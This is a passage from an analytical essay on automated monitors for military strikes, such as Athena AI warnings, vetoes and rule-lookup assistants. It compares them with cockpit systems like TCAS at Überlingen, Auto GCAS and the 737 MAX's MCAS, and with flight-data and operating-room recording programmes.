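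They also argue that a system which can only stop attacks will never attack a protected person. This is true before launch, but a missile already in the air has to come down somewhere, so the failsafe instruction must send it to a place that will still be empty when it arrives.

One argument for the narrow version in 2018 was that it needed only existing technology, while the broad one might need human-level AI that would never fit inside a weapon. That argument is now much weaker. Stephen Bornstein, who co-founded the company behind Athena AI, told Inside Unmanned Systems (*Eyes at the Edge*) that its software once processed one 720p video frame per second and now processes five 4K frames per second on hardware of the same size. Because a 4K frame has nine times as many pixels, that is 45 times as much image data. Language models have also become much better at applying written rules to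 a described situation. Limited capability is therefore a poor reason to keep proportionality judgments out of the machine. A better reason is that people disagree about the right answer.

Thorne (2020), a US Air Force officer, takes the opposite view in *Warriors and War Algorithms*, arguing that AI should help with proportionality because it could predict a weapon's effects and the resulting civilian harm more accurately. The two positions can be reconciled. How many people a bomb will probably kill is a question of fact, and software may well estimate it better than a worksheet does. A force can use that estimate without letting the weapon judge whether the number is excessive.

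A narrow list also leaves out a great deal of harm. Galliott and Scholz hope AI could prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. A train carries no protective emblem, so a weapon that checked only for emblems, listed sites and signs of surrender would destroy the bridge with the train on it. It would also have failed to detect the child in the Kabul courtyard. A programmer could add trains and children to the list, but the law sometimes permits an attack that endangers them. An absolute ban would therefore go beyond the law, and any exception would require the weighing that Galliott and Scholz want to avoid.

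They also worry that people who rely on a machine for difficult decisions will become worse at making them, but expect the normal targeting process to control that risk if the veto is narrow. Minab is a reason to doubt this, since some staff there relied on a check that didn't exist. Planners who know that a missile won't strike a hospital may look less carefully for hospitals, and also for schools, which the missile might not recognise.

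### Athena AI

Athena AI applies the same idea but only warns the operator, who makes the decision. Roberson, Bornstein, Scholz and colleagues (2022) write in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* that they built the project on minimally-just AI from its start in 2018.

Its classifier searches video for protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury. When it finds one, it alerts the operator that the person or object is protected from attack. The screen also shows the probability of blast damage and the classifier's confidence. Civilians are harder to identify than white flags or red crosses, which are designed to be seen from a distance, because a civilian may look exactly like a fighter who has put down his rifle.

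To write the rules, the team began with scenarios from a former military legal officer, each about a hard decision with limited intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and specialists in human factors then discussed how code could support the law and the rules of engagement. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months, considering the classifier's performance, changes in the law and advice from experts on the legal review of weapons. That is often enough for treaties, which change slowly, but rules of engagement can change overnight, so a customer would need a faster way to update them.

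Much of the testing had not yet been done in 2022. A company information sheet from Athena AI (2023) lists independent reviews by Deakin University and by the human factors group of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, a government research agency. Bornstein told Inside Unmanned Systems that the agency had tried Athena in an exercise with air controllers, in which civilians and protected people changed roles during the exercise. He said the controllers made faster and more lawful decisions with Athena, but he gave no figures and had a commercial interest in the product.

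*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for the Australian Army that gives more detailed but less encouraging evidence. The experiment put mock labels like Athena's on video clips rather than testing Athena itself. Officer cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues 500 metres away. A stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label, some a wrong one and some none. The 54 cadets in the first round saw clear footage, and 27 others saw a darker, blurred version.

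The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. When the footage was clear, cadets decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with a correct label, 78.2 per cent with no label and 75.9 per cent with a wrong one.

Many of the errors were the kind Athena is meant to prevent. In one set of clips the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, the estimated chance of a correct decision about a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label was 94 per cent if he held a rifle and 32 per cent if he held the camera, which means about two in three cadets would have shot him when he held the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before firing, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Such mistakes also happen in war. Thorne cites a US Marine whose team killed a civilian holding a shoe because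 they thought he was throwing a grenade.

The results undermine the assumption that a correct warning will change what a person does. The label "camera" may not stop a cadet who believes his own eyes. But the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. Across the full set of clips, half the labels were wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake, which was sensible. The clips lasted about 20 seconds, and some cadets felt no urgency. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

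Athena has changed owners twice since then. SightLine Applications (2025), a US maker of video-processing software, announced in March 2025 that it had bought Athena. Business News Australia's *SightLine Applications in strategic US defence play by acquiring Brisbane's Athena AI* reported that Bornstein became SightLine's chief product officer. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Launches with Software for SOCOM* (2025) reported that by August the merged firm had renamed itself Sightline Intelligence and launched "Aided Target Recognition" for customers such as US special operations forces. In April 2026 Acron Technologies (2026) announced that it had bought Sightline, which it described as a specialist in AI processing and target recognition.

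The emphasis on finding targets wasn't entirely new. Skyborne, an Australian maker of small armed drones, had promoted Athena as a way to shorten the time between sensing a target and firing at it. A classifier that can tell civilians from soldiers can be used to find targets as well as to avoid harming civilians. In 2025 Bornstein still described a "wave-off" if a civilian enters the strike radius, and said that a human must authorise every attack. It is unclear whether Sightline's current customers buy that function or keep it switched on.

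### Assistants that look up the rules

A newer type of design lets the operator ask questions. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that the operator can talk to in a chat window. The researchers, who work for the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, illustrate the concept with a story and have not tested a product.

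In the story, an enemy armoured vehicle leaves a demilitarised zone and stops near a school. The operator asks whether it is now a valid target. The assistant consults the standing procedures and answers that it isn't, because of the school. It then detects movement around the vehicle but can't see clearly, so it suggests sending a drone. The drone finds wounded soldiers, and the assistant checks the rules again and reports that there is no valid target. The assistant approves of an attack on a separate convoy only after the convoy has passed a certain point. The operator can overrule the assistant at any time, and the system logs the whole exchange.

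The suggestion to send a drone is the best part of this design because it addresses the uncertainty before anyone makes a decision. The answer about the school is more doubtful. An armoured vehicle remains a lawful target when parked near a school, although proportionality and precaution may require the attackers to wait until it moves. A force may adopt a stricter rule, which the assistant would be right to apply, but the operator should know whether the "no" is based on the law or on local policy.

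The designers suggest finding the relevant rule with a hand-built map of the rules, a language model that retrieves documents before it answers, or both. Anneken and colleagues warn that such a model gives bad advice if the documents are outdated or wrong. For example, an assistant that retrieved the 2015 US instruction on estimating civilian harm would quote it accurately and enforce a casualty cutoff that US doctrine has since dropped.

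An answer can also leave out a condition. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an official as saying that AI produced more plans than people did, and faster, but that not all of them were workable. He gave the example of software that matches a target with an infrared-guided weapon but overlooks cloud cover. Models have improved quickly, so that fault may already be rare. A rules assistant could make a similar mistake by quoting a prohibition without its exception, and a busy operator could not easily notice.

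The same assistant also tells the operator whether a vehicle is hostile and then whether the rules allow an attack on it. If it misidentifies the vehicle, its legal answer will be wrong too. A separate program that assesses the scene independently would be a better check.

### An ambulance eight seconds before impact

Suppose that a crew has launched a guided missile at a parked ammunition lorry in an empty street. Eight seconds before impact, an ambulance turns the corner. The missile's camera needs one second to recognise the red cross, and the missile needs three seconds to steer to an empty field that the planners chose as a failsafe. The time left for a human decision is therefore:

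8 − 1 − 3 = 4 seconds

If the software can only warn, it alerts the operator, who must read the message, look at the picture, decide and send a command. If that takes five seconds, the command arrives one second too late and the missile hits the street while the ambulance is there.

A hold can pause a weapon on the ground but not a missile in flight, so the designers must decide what the missile does if nobody responds. If it turns away by default, a named officer has four seconds to order it to continue, and the ambulance survives if the officer is too slow. If it continues by default, the hold is only a warning, and the strike goes ahead unless someone stops it.

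With a veto, the missile turns away as soon as it recognises the cross, and nobody can override it. The result is the same as with the hold unless the officer has a good reason to continue, as they might if the lorry were a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded town. With the hold, the officer would have only four seconds to judge whether the expected harm had become excessive.

None of these powers can save the ambulance if it appears only three seconds before impact, and none can stop an unguided shell once a crew has fired it. Checking the surrounding streets before launch would therefore help in more cases than a veto in flight, because an ambulance eight seconds away is probably already on the next road.

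### False emblems and altered ones

An enemy who knows that a missile will turn away from a red cross has a reason to paint one on a tank. Galliott and Scholz answer that this would be perfidy, which Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits. But Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to have protected status. Painting a cross on a tank only to avoid attack falls under a separate ban on misusing the emblem. An enemy who breaks other laws of war may ignore both bans.

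Their practical replies are more useful. The attacker can ask the Red Cross whether it has a facility at the site, and wide-area surveillance can pick out new crosses because the emblem is so distinctive. Once planners know that a cross is false, it is no longer unexpected and will not stop the next missile. This works well for buildings but poorly for vehicles, because a crew can paint a cross overnight and drive somewhere else, where the cross will be unexpected again the next morning.

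A false red cross can also deceive a pilot, who should hesitate on seeing the emblem. Few would conclude that pilots ought to ignore it, but a machine that always treats a cross as genuine would reward cheating more reliably than a pilot does. If false crosses then became common, planners would start to list every cross as expected, and real ambulances would lose the protection. A hold reduces this danger because an officer can override it when other evidence shows that the cross is false, for instance if the vehicle displaying it has just fired a rocket.

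An enemy could also trick the classifier in ways that would not fool people, making it detect an emblem where there is none or miss a real one. Galliott and Scholz discuss research in which small changes to a road sign made software misread it every time. Other researchers found that a more complete system, which first located the sign in the scene, read the same signs correctly. A camera on a moving missile, viewing objects from many angles and in changing light, is probably harder to fool than one in a laboratory.

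Galliott and Scholz propose publishing the code and training images so that many people can find and fix weaknesses, though attackers could study them too. On balance, publication seems right for emblem recognition, because every army has an interest in protecting its own medics and poorer forces could afford the technology.

If the software misses a real cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software, provided that having the software has not made the people involved less careful.

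### When the machine stops the wrong strike

Deptula complains that under strict rules, nobody counts the people who die because a strike did not happen. This complaint applies more strongly to a veto. In an invented example, five out of 1,000 strikes have an unexpected ambulance or surrendering soldier at the target, and the software detects four of them. It also wrongly stops 2 per cent of the other 995 strikes, or about 20. If each correct stop saves three lives, the veto saves 12. It does more harm than good if the 20 wrong stops lead to more than 12 deaths in total, or more than 0.6 each on average.

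Wrongly stopping a planned strike on a warehouse probably wastes a missile and an hour, but wrongly stopping a strike meant to protect troops who are about to lose their position could easily lead to more than 0.6 deaths. Whether a veto is a good idea can therefore depend on the kind of strike, even if the software is equally accurate for both. A force could use a hold for planned strikes and only a warning when its own troops are under fire. At Kunduz, though, this rule would have produced only a warning, because of the false belief that troops were in danger.

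### Whether soldiers would accept a machine that reports them

Arkin's reporting robot addresses a problem that better information can't solve. In 2011 a British marine, Sergeant Alexander Blackman, shot dead a badly wounded Taliban prisoner. As Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recount, he then told his teammates that it should go no further and that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. He already knew the man was wounded, so a label marking him as wounded would have added nothing. Blackman counted on his comrades' silence, which he could not have done if a machine had reported the shot. In 2020 an official Australian inquiry also found credible evidence that 25 Australian military personnel were involved in the unlawful killing of 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan.

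One objection is that soldiers would resent a robot that reports them. They might leave it behind, block its camera or take a prisoner out of its view. The survey Arkin cites supports this objection, because troops who won't report a comrade are unlikely to welcome a machine that does. False reports would add to the resentment. If cadets stopped trusting a label after one mistake, soldiers would probably not trust a robot that had wrongly accused one of them of murder.

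A narrow remit would help, for the same reason it helps Galliott and Scholz's weapon. The robot could report only violence against people who are wounded, detained or trying to surrender, and keep the video so that the accused can respond to it. Soldiers would have less to fear from this than from a robot that recorded every missed step and rude word. Giving the robot a job that soldiers value, such as finding mines, would also help, because leaving it behind would then put them at risk.

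Someone also has to act on the report. Just under 10 per cent of the troops in Arkin's survey said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and he quotes a study's finding that combat commanders in Vietnam saw the laws of war as unnecessary and unrealistic. If the robot had reported only to commanders like these, Blackman's prediction that the matter would go no further might well have come true, so the report would have to reach an investigator outside the unit.

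## Cockpit systems that warn, instruct or take control

Arkin's team tested its ethical governor in simulation, which can't show how soldiers would adapt to using it. Pilots, however, have worked for half a century with devices that check them against a fixed limit. Ground-proximity warning systems sound an alarm. The airborne collision avoidance system tells the crew to climb or descend. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes control of the aircraft. That goes beyond all four of a monitor's powers, since even a veto only stops what a person is doing. These devices act during the flight, unlike the recordings that airlines review afterwards.

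### Ground-proximity warning

Crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside or the sea because they don't realize how close they are to it. The aviation industry calls this controlled flight into terrain. After several such crashes in the early 1970s, especially one in the Florida Everglades, US regulators required airlines to carry ground-proximity warning systems from December 1975, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots.

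The first units relied on a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground below. They could measure the aircraft's height and how fast the ground was getting closer, but could not detect the ground ahead. An aircraft that flies level at 80 metres per second, 300 metres above a slope that rises one metre in five, will hit it in about 19 seconds. If the slope rises one metre in one, the crew has less than four seconds. Newer units also compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain.

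AOPA writes that the first units earned a reputation for false alarms. Even so, Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety*, from the news site of the UN aviation agency ICAO, reports that the rate of these accidents has fallen by a factor of seven since 1998, or about 86 per cent, and that almost 99 per cent of flights now carry some form of terrain warning. NBAA (2026), a US business aviation association, credits the newer units with a 98 per cent drop among airlines over two decades. The two figures cover different groups of aircraft. Aircraft also gained better navigation and electronic displays in that time, so the alarm probably explains only part of the decline.

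Business aviation has done less well. NBAA counts 38 accidents of this kind involving jets and turboprops between 2017 and 2025, with 114 deaths. Richard Meikle, who leads its working group on the problem, says that pilots' response rates to the alarm are generally "quite poor", day and night, over both mountains and flat land. Some pilots seem to think they have more time than they do, and others don't believe the warning. Pilots have reported alerts during an ordinary visual approach to an airport near Las Vegas, and such alerts give a crew some reason to doubt the next one.

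Warnings alone helped fighter pilots even less. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 received six different warning systems before the automatic one, and that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A pilot who has passed out can't respond to an alarm. Conscious pilots often found that the alarms came too early, so they ignored them or switched them off.

One of NBAA's training scenarios gives the pilots a wrong altimeter setting, so their instruments show the correct path while the aircraft is dangerously low. A warning device that used the same altimeter would make the same error. A radio altimeter isn't affected, because it measures the distance to the ground directly. At Minab, a recent picture of the school, or any other source that did not depend on the target database, would have been a similarly independent check.

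### Überlingen: one crew obeyed the machine and the other obeyed the controller

TCAS, the collision avoidance system that most airliners carry, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When one comes too close, TCAS first announces "traffic". If the danger persists, it gives each crew an instruction, and the two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

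Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minute before they collided.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
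|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the crew starts down | TCAS: "descend, descend", and the captain obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

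The Tupolev's co-pilot, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people died.

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the direct telephone lines and the conflict alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him.

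The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either source of instructions would have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. At the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft would have moved about 775 feet vertically in the 31 seconds left after the allowed reaction time, so if both crews had obeyed TCAS, they would have passed roughly 1,550 feet apart. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended, and they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart.

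TCAS could reverse its instructions, but only when the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft were descending together less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS never reversed its instructions.

The rules were unclear about whether the Tupolev crew should follow TCAS or air traffic control. Their manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. ICAO's procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority". The crew had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

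In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. BFU later added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the one TCAS instructs. ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account of the accident.

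That order of priority makes sense because a crew that obeys TCAS is relying on the other crew to obey it too, and because TCAS has more recent data than the controller. The controller's screen updated only every 12 seconds, and he told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already descended about 400 feet. He also said it was to their right when it was to their left.

A gunship crew could face the same conflict. If headquarters at Bagram had warned the Kunduz crew that their target was a hospital while the air controller kept describing it as the right building, the crew would have had seconds to choose between them. A force that installs a monitor therefore needs to decide in advance whether crews should follow the monitor or the controller when the two disagree. The aviation rule is easier to accept than its military equivalent would be, because an unnecessary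 thousand-foot climb costs an airline almost nothing, but soldiers can die if a crew holds fire unnecessarily.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014. According to Air Force Magazine, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when the aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has blacked out in a hard turn.

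Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software finds the aircraft's position from GPS and from instruments that track its motion. It scans the map ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a simple profile of the terrain. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by Skoog, the NASA manager of the test programme, describes how the software continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency recovery now. The calculation includes a short delay, a roll to level the wings, a pull-up and a climb. If the predicted path is about to touch the profile, the software starts the recovery.

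Earlier warnings were based on altitude, but the Auto GCAS engineers used time. In half a second, an aircraft loses 100 metres of height in a dive at 200 metres per second, but only 10 metres in a shallow descent at 20 metres per second. An alarm at a fixed height would come too late in the dive or annoy a pilot flying low on purpose.

To find out how long Auto GCAS could wait before acting, pilots dived towards the ground from many angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) adds that the pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. They wanted to pull up at least about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would work. Auto GCAS acts between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds before that moment. By then, a pilot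 who intended to pull up would already have done so, so the software rarely interrupts a deliberate manoeuvre.

It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back. Arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other to show that a recovery is near.

The pilot can switch the system off or pull harder than it does. The first pilot it saved pulled at seven times the force of gravity and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have alone. In an earlier test version, pilots could override everything. Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, said that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The engineers then stopped the pilot from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery, but a pilot could still end the recovery by pressing a switch on the stick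 or pushing forward with 19 pounds of force.

The engineers ranked their design priorities:

1. Do no harm. The software acts only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse.
2. Do not get in the way of the mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

It may seem odd to put the purpose of the system last, but pilots choose whether to leave it on:

accidents prevented = share it would prevent when on × share of flying time it is on

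Lyons and colleagues estimate that the system could have prevented up to 98 per cent of past accidents. If annoyed pilots switched it off half the time, it would prevent up to 49 per cent. A gentler version that could prevent only 80 per cent would save more lives if every pilot left it on. Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, whose main reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms.

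Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count. Tal Galaor, who heads the manufacturer Lockheed Martin in Israel, gave these figures at a conference where she announced that Israel would fit the system, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts exceed an early forecast of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service, reported in Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*.

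Auto GCAS depends on other aircraft systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when an F-16 in South Korea lost part of its electrical power just after take-off, its navigation instruments and Auto GCAS failed within half a minute, and the jet crashed.

Over-trust is harder to rule out. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more recklessly, and that the arrows could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit. Their interviews don't show how often this happens.

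### The 737 MAX

Boeing also let software move the 737 MAX's controls against the pilots' wishes, and 346 people died in two crashes. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when the wings seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

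On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. The captain repeatedly raised the nose with a switch on his control wheel, but each time MCAS pushed it back down about five seconds after he released the switch. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

After that crash, Boeing reminded crews that they could cut power to the motor that MCAS used. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so in March 2019, after another false reading. This override left them to move the control surface by hand, which they couldn't do at such high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

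MCAS failed the first of Auto GCAS's design priorities, to do no harm. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It also acts only once for each event, and its strength is limited so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back.

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the first. In a hypothetical case where each sensor gives a dangerous reading on one flight in 100,000, software that uses one sensor will act wrongly that often. Two independent sensors would both be wrong on only one flight in 10 billion. But if a common cause, such as a maintenance error, makes both give dangerous readings on one flight in a million, the combined rate is about one in a million, which is only ten times lower than with one sensor.

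A strike monitor that compares two databases gains little if staff copied one from the other.

### Does the analogy hold for strikes?

Auto GCAS and terrain warning benefit from conditions that a strike monitor may not have. The table compares three checks: a search of the no-strike list, positive identification and proportionality.

| Condition in the cockpit | No-strike lookup | Positive identification | Proportionality |
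|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is measurable | Yes, if the list is right | In part | No |
| The person wants what the machine protects | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| Someone can count false alarms | Yes | Some of them | No |
| A success is visible | Yes | Rarely | No |
| The safe action costs little | If the target can wait | If the target can wait | If the target can wait |

A no-strike lookup most resembles terrain warning, because software can measure the distance from an aimpoint to a hospital as easily as the distance from an aircraft to a mountain. The no-strike map is less reliable than a terrain map, though, because clinics move and a military compound can become a school. Unlike terrain, which is always a hazard, a hospital can also lose its legal protection.

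Some parts of identification are measurable, such as whether the car on the screen is the one the team was following an hour ago. But whether its driver is a bomber depends on his intentions, which no sensor can detect. Proportionality depends on the military advantage, and software has no unit for measuring that.

Hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground, and doing so is usually fatal. Pilots can therefore more easily accept being overruled by a system. The Kunduz crew didn't want to attack a hospital either, so looking up the target would have served their own aim.

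When identifying its target, the Kabul strike cell also wanted to find the right car, but it was already sure that it had. A disoriented pilot can be just as sure that he is flying level, but his instruments can show which way is up whatever he believes. The strike cell had no instrument that could show who Ahmadi was. In proportionality decisions, the interests conflict because the commander gains the military advantage while other people's families suffer the harm. The commander, like many officers in Gaza, therefore has less reason to welcome an objection.

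Cockpit false alarms can be counted because pilots notice every unwanted pull-up. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights, without a failure. Staff could similarly count a lookup's false alarms by checking whether each flagged building is a hospital. They would need to count hospitals that the enemy has turned into firing positions separately, because those buildings are correctly flagged as being on the list but the strike may be lawful.

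False alarms are much harder to count when the warning is about a person. If a warning stops a strike on a man in a car, he drives away, and the force may never learn who he was. Even after the Kabul strike, the military took nearly three weeks to accept that it had killed the wrong man. A warning about proportionality is a false alarm if the harm would not have been excessive, and two careful lawyers may disagree about whether it would have been.

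In one F-16 training flight, a student blacked out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity and fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, could only shout over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic system rolled it upright and made it climb. Without that recovery, the student would have died in less than four seconds. O'Sullivan told Airman Magazine that at first he didn't know whether the student had woken up in time, and that he found out from the cockpit display recording.

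A lookup could leave similar proof. The log would show that the crew's aimpoint was on a hospital and when the warning came, and the hospital would still be standing for anyone to check. After a cancelled strike on a suspect, observers might see only a man going home, as an innocent man would, or a bomber who had postponed his attack. If a proportionality warning stops a strike, the force sees neither the deaths it avoided nor the advantage it gave up.

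Auto GCAS also has the advantage that a safe action is nearly always available. Pulling up avoids the ground, and the software acts so late that taking control removes no useful choice from the pilot. An officer about to approve a strike still has choices, and waiting is safe only if the target isn't urgent, which the software can't determine from the no-strike list.

A strike monitor should also act earlier than Auto GCAS, which waits until the last second because it can still complete the rescue alone. The monitor usually needs a person to look at a picture, call someone or find another source, and at Kunduz a minute was barely enough for that. It should therefore search the list when staff first propose the target, and again before the crew fires, in case the aimpoint has moved.

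## Recording professionals at work: flights, operating rooms and police patrols

A monitor that only records can't interrupt a strike, so it would not have prevented the attack on the hospital at Kunduz. But if crews had taken off without the no-strike list on earlier missions, commanders could have seen the pattern in its recordings before a crew hit a hospital. Airlines, some hospitals and some police departments already record their staff and use software to search the results. The staff mostly want to know whether an employer or regulator can punish them for what the recordings show.

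### How airlines monitor ordinary flights

An airliner's recorders store its speed, height, bank angle and many other measurements, most of them once a second. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes how airlines check this data. Staff typically collect it from the aircraft every 3 to 20 days, and software compares it with limits the airline has chosen. Each time a flight crosses a limit, the software logs an "exceedance", such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach or a bank steeper than 45 degrees. An airline might only count the 45-degree banks but ask the crew about any that reached 60 degrees.

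Experienced pilots then check whether the flight really departed from normal practice. For example, an aircraft that moves away from the radio beam leading to one runway may just be moving across to land on the parallel one.

The software can also compare all flights, including those that stayed within the limits. If every type of aircraft descends unusually fast at one airport, the approach procedure there is probably at fault. If only one type does, the airline should look at that aircraft or its pilots' training. The FAA writes that combined data from many flights has been more useful than detailed data from a single flight for finding the causes of systemic problems.

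### Who sees the pilot's name

The airline hides the crew's identity early in the process. A "gatekeeper", usually a captain chosen by the pilots' union, can look up who was flying, but only for a limited time. Nobody may question a pilot about an exceedance unless the gatekeeper agrees, and normally the gatekeeper contacts the pilot.

The FAA adopted the rule that protects US pilots, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), because airlines and pilots' unions threatened to leave the voluntary scheme without it. The FAA first proposed to give up "punitive" use of the data but keep the right to use it for "remedial" enforcement. It gave up that right too after most commenters objected strongly. It now promises not to use data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must send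 the FAA summary data and correct the problems it finds, or risk losing approval. Pilots also need protection from their employer, which a union agreement or a written company policy provides.

The rule restricts what the FAA does with the recordings, but inspectors may still act against a pilot over anything they see for themselves. The FAA expects to use the summaries to decide where to send inspectors.

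The UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* makes monitoring compulsory for aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kilograms and requires it to be non-punitive. But the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, which explains how airlines can comply, allows them to withdraw confidentiality for gross negligence or a "significant continuing safety concern". A British pilot who kept making the same innocent mistake could therefore lose anonymity, while the US exception covers only crimes and deliberate acts. The European Union (2014) calls the general principle "just culture", which protects staff from punishment for decisions that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations.

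### Does flight data monitoring prevent accidents?

Recording flight data probably improves safety, but the evidence is much weaker than for Auto GCAS, whose engineers can count the pilots it saved. The FAA relies on a demonstration programme that began in 1995 and found that the data could significantly improve safety and training. That finding is a judgement about the data's usefulness, and the FAA gives no figure for accidents prevented.

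Twelve US operators had a flight-data monitoring programme in 2001, and PolicyRisk's *FAA Seeks Renewal for Flight Safety Data Sharing Program* (2026) counts 57 existing programmes and 12 new ones. But airlines also adopt monitoring because it saves money, so its spread is weak evidence that it improves safety.

Serious accidents are too rare for a single airline to measure the effect. Suppose an airline has one every ten years on average and monitoring halves the risk. The chance of ten years without an accident is:

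without monitoring: e^(−1) ≈ 37 per cent

with monitoring: e^(−0.5) ≈ 61 per cent

Ten years without a crash would therefore be unsurprising either way. But the airline can measure whether steep banks and fast approaches become less common after it changes its training. A military that recorded its strike decisions would have the same difficulty with rare disasters like Kunduz, but it could count missed steps.

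### Recorders in the operating room

The surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed a recorder for operating rooms called the OR Black Box. According to U of T Magazine's *What Really Makes Surgery Safer*, it captures video, sound, the patient's vital signs and, through wearable devices, the clinicians' heart rates. Patricia Trbovich, a professor at the University of Toronto, uses it to study what goes right as well as what goes wrong.

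Operating room recordings can be used to score how teams carry out the surgical safety checklist, which the World Health Organization promotes and the team goes through together. Researchers used to need an observer in the room, which limited how many operations they could study. In *Remote assessment of real-world surgical safety checklist performance*, Riley, Etheridge and colleagues instead used recordings from seven North American academic medical centres.

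In *The OR Black Box*, Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) analysed 3,879 planned operations at one hospital. They looked at two parts of the surgical checklist, the time-out before the first cut and the debrief at the end of the operation. For each part, they scored whether the team did it (compliance), whether team members took part (engagement) and how well they went through the content (quality).

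| Phase | Compliance | Engagement | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist | 81% | 84% | 67% |
| Time-out | 100% | 98% | 61% |
| Debrief | 81% | 98% | 66% |
| Debrief after a change in hospital policy | 85% | 88% | 71% |

Al Abbas and colleagues report that all three debrief scores improved after the hospital changed its policy. But the engagement score apparently fell by ten points, so one of its two figures is probably a misprint. The study covers a single hospital, and Grantcharov, who developed the recorder, is a co-author.

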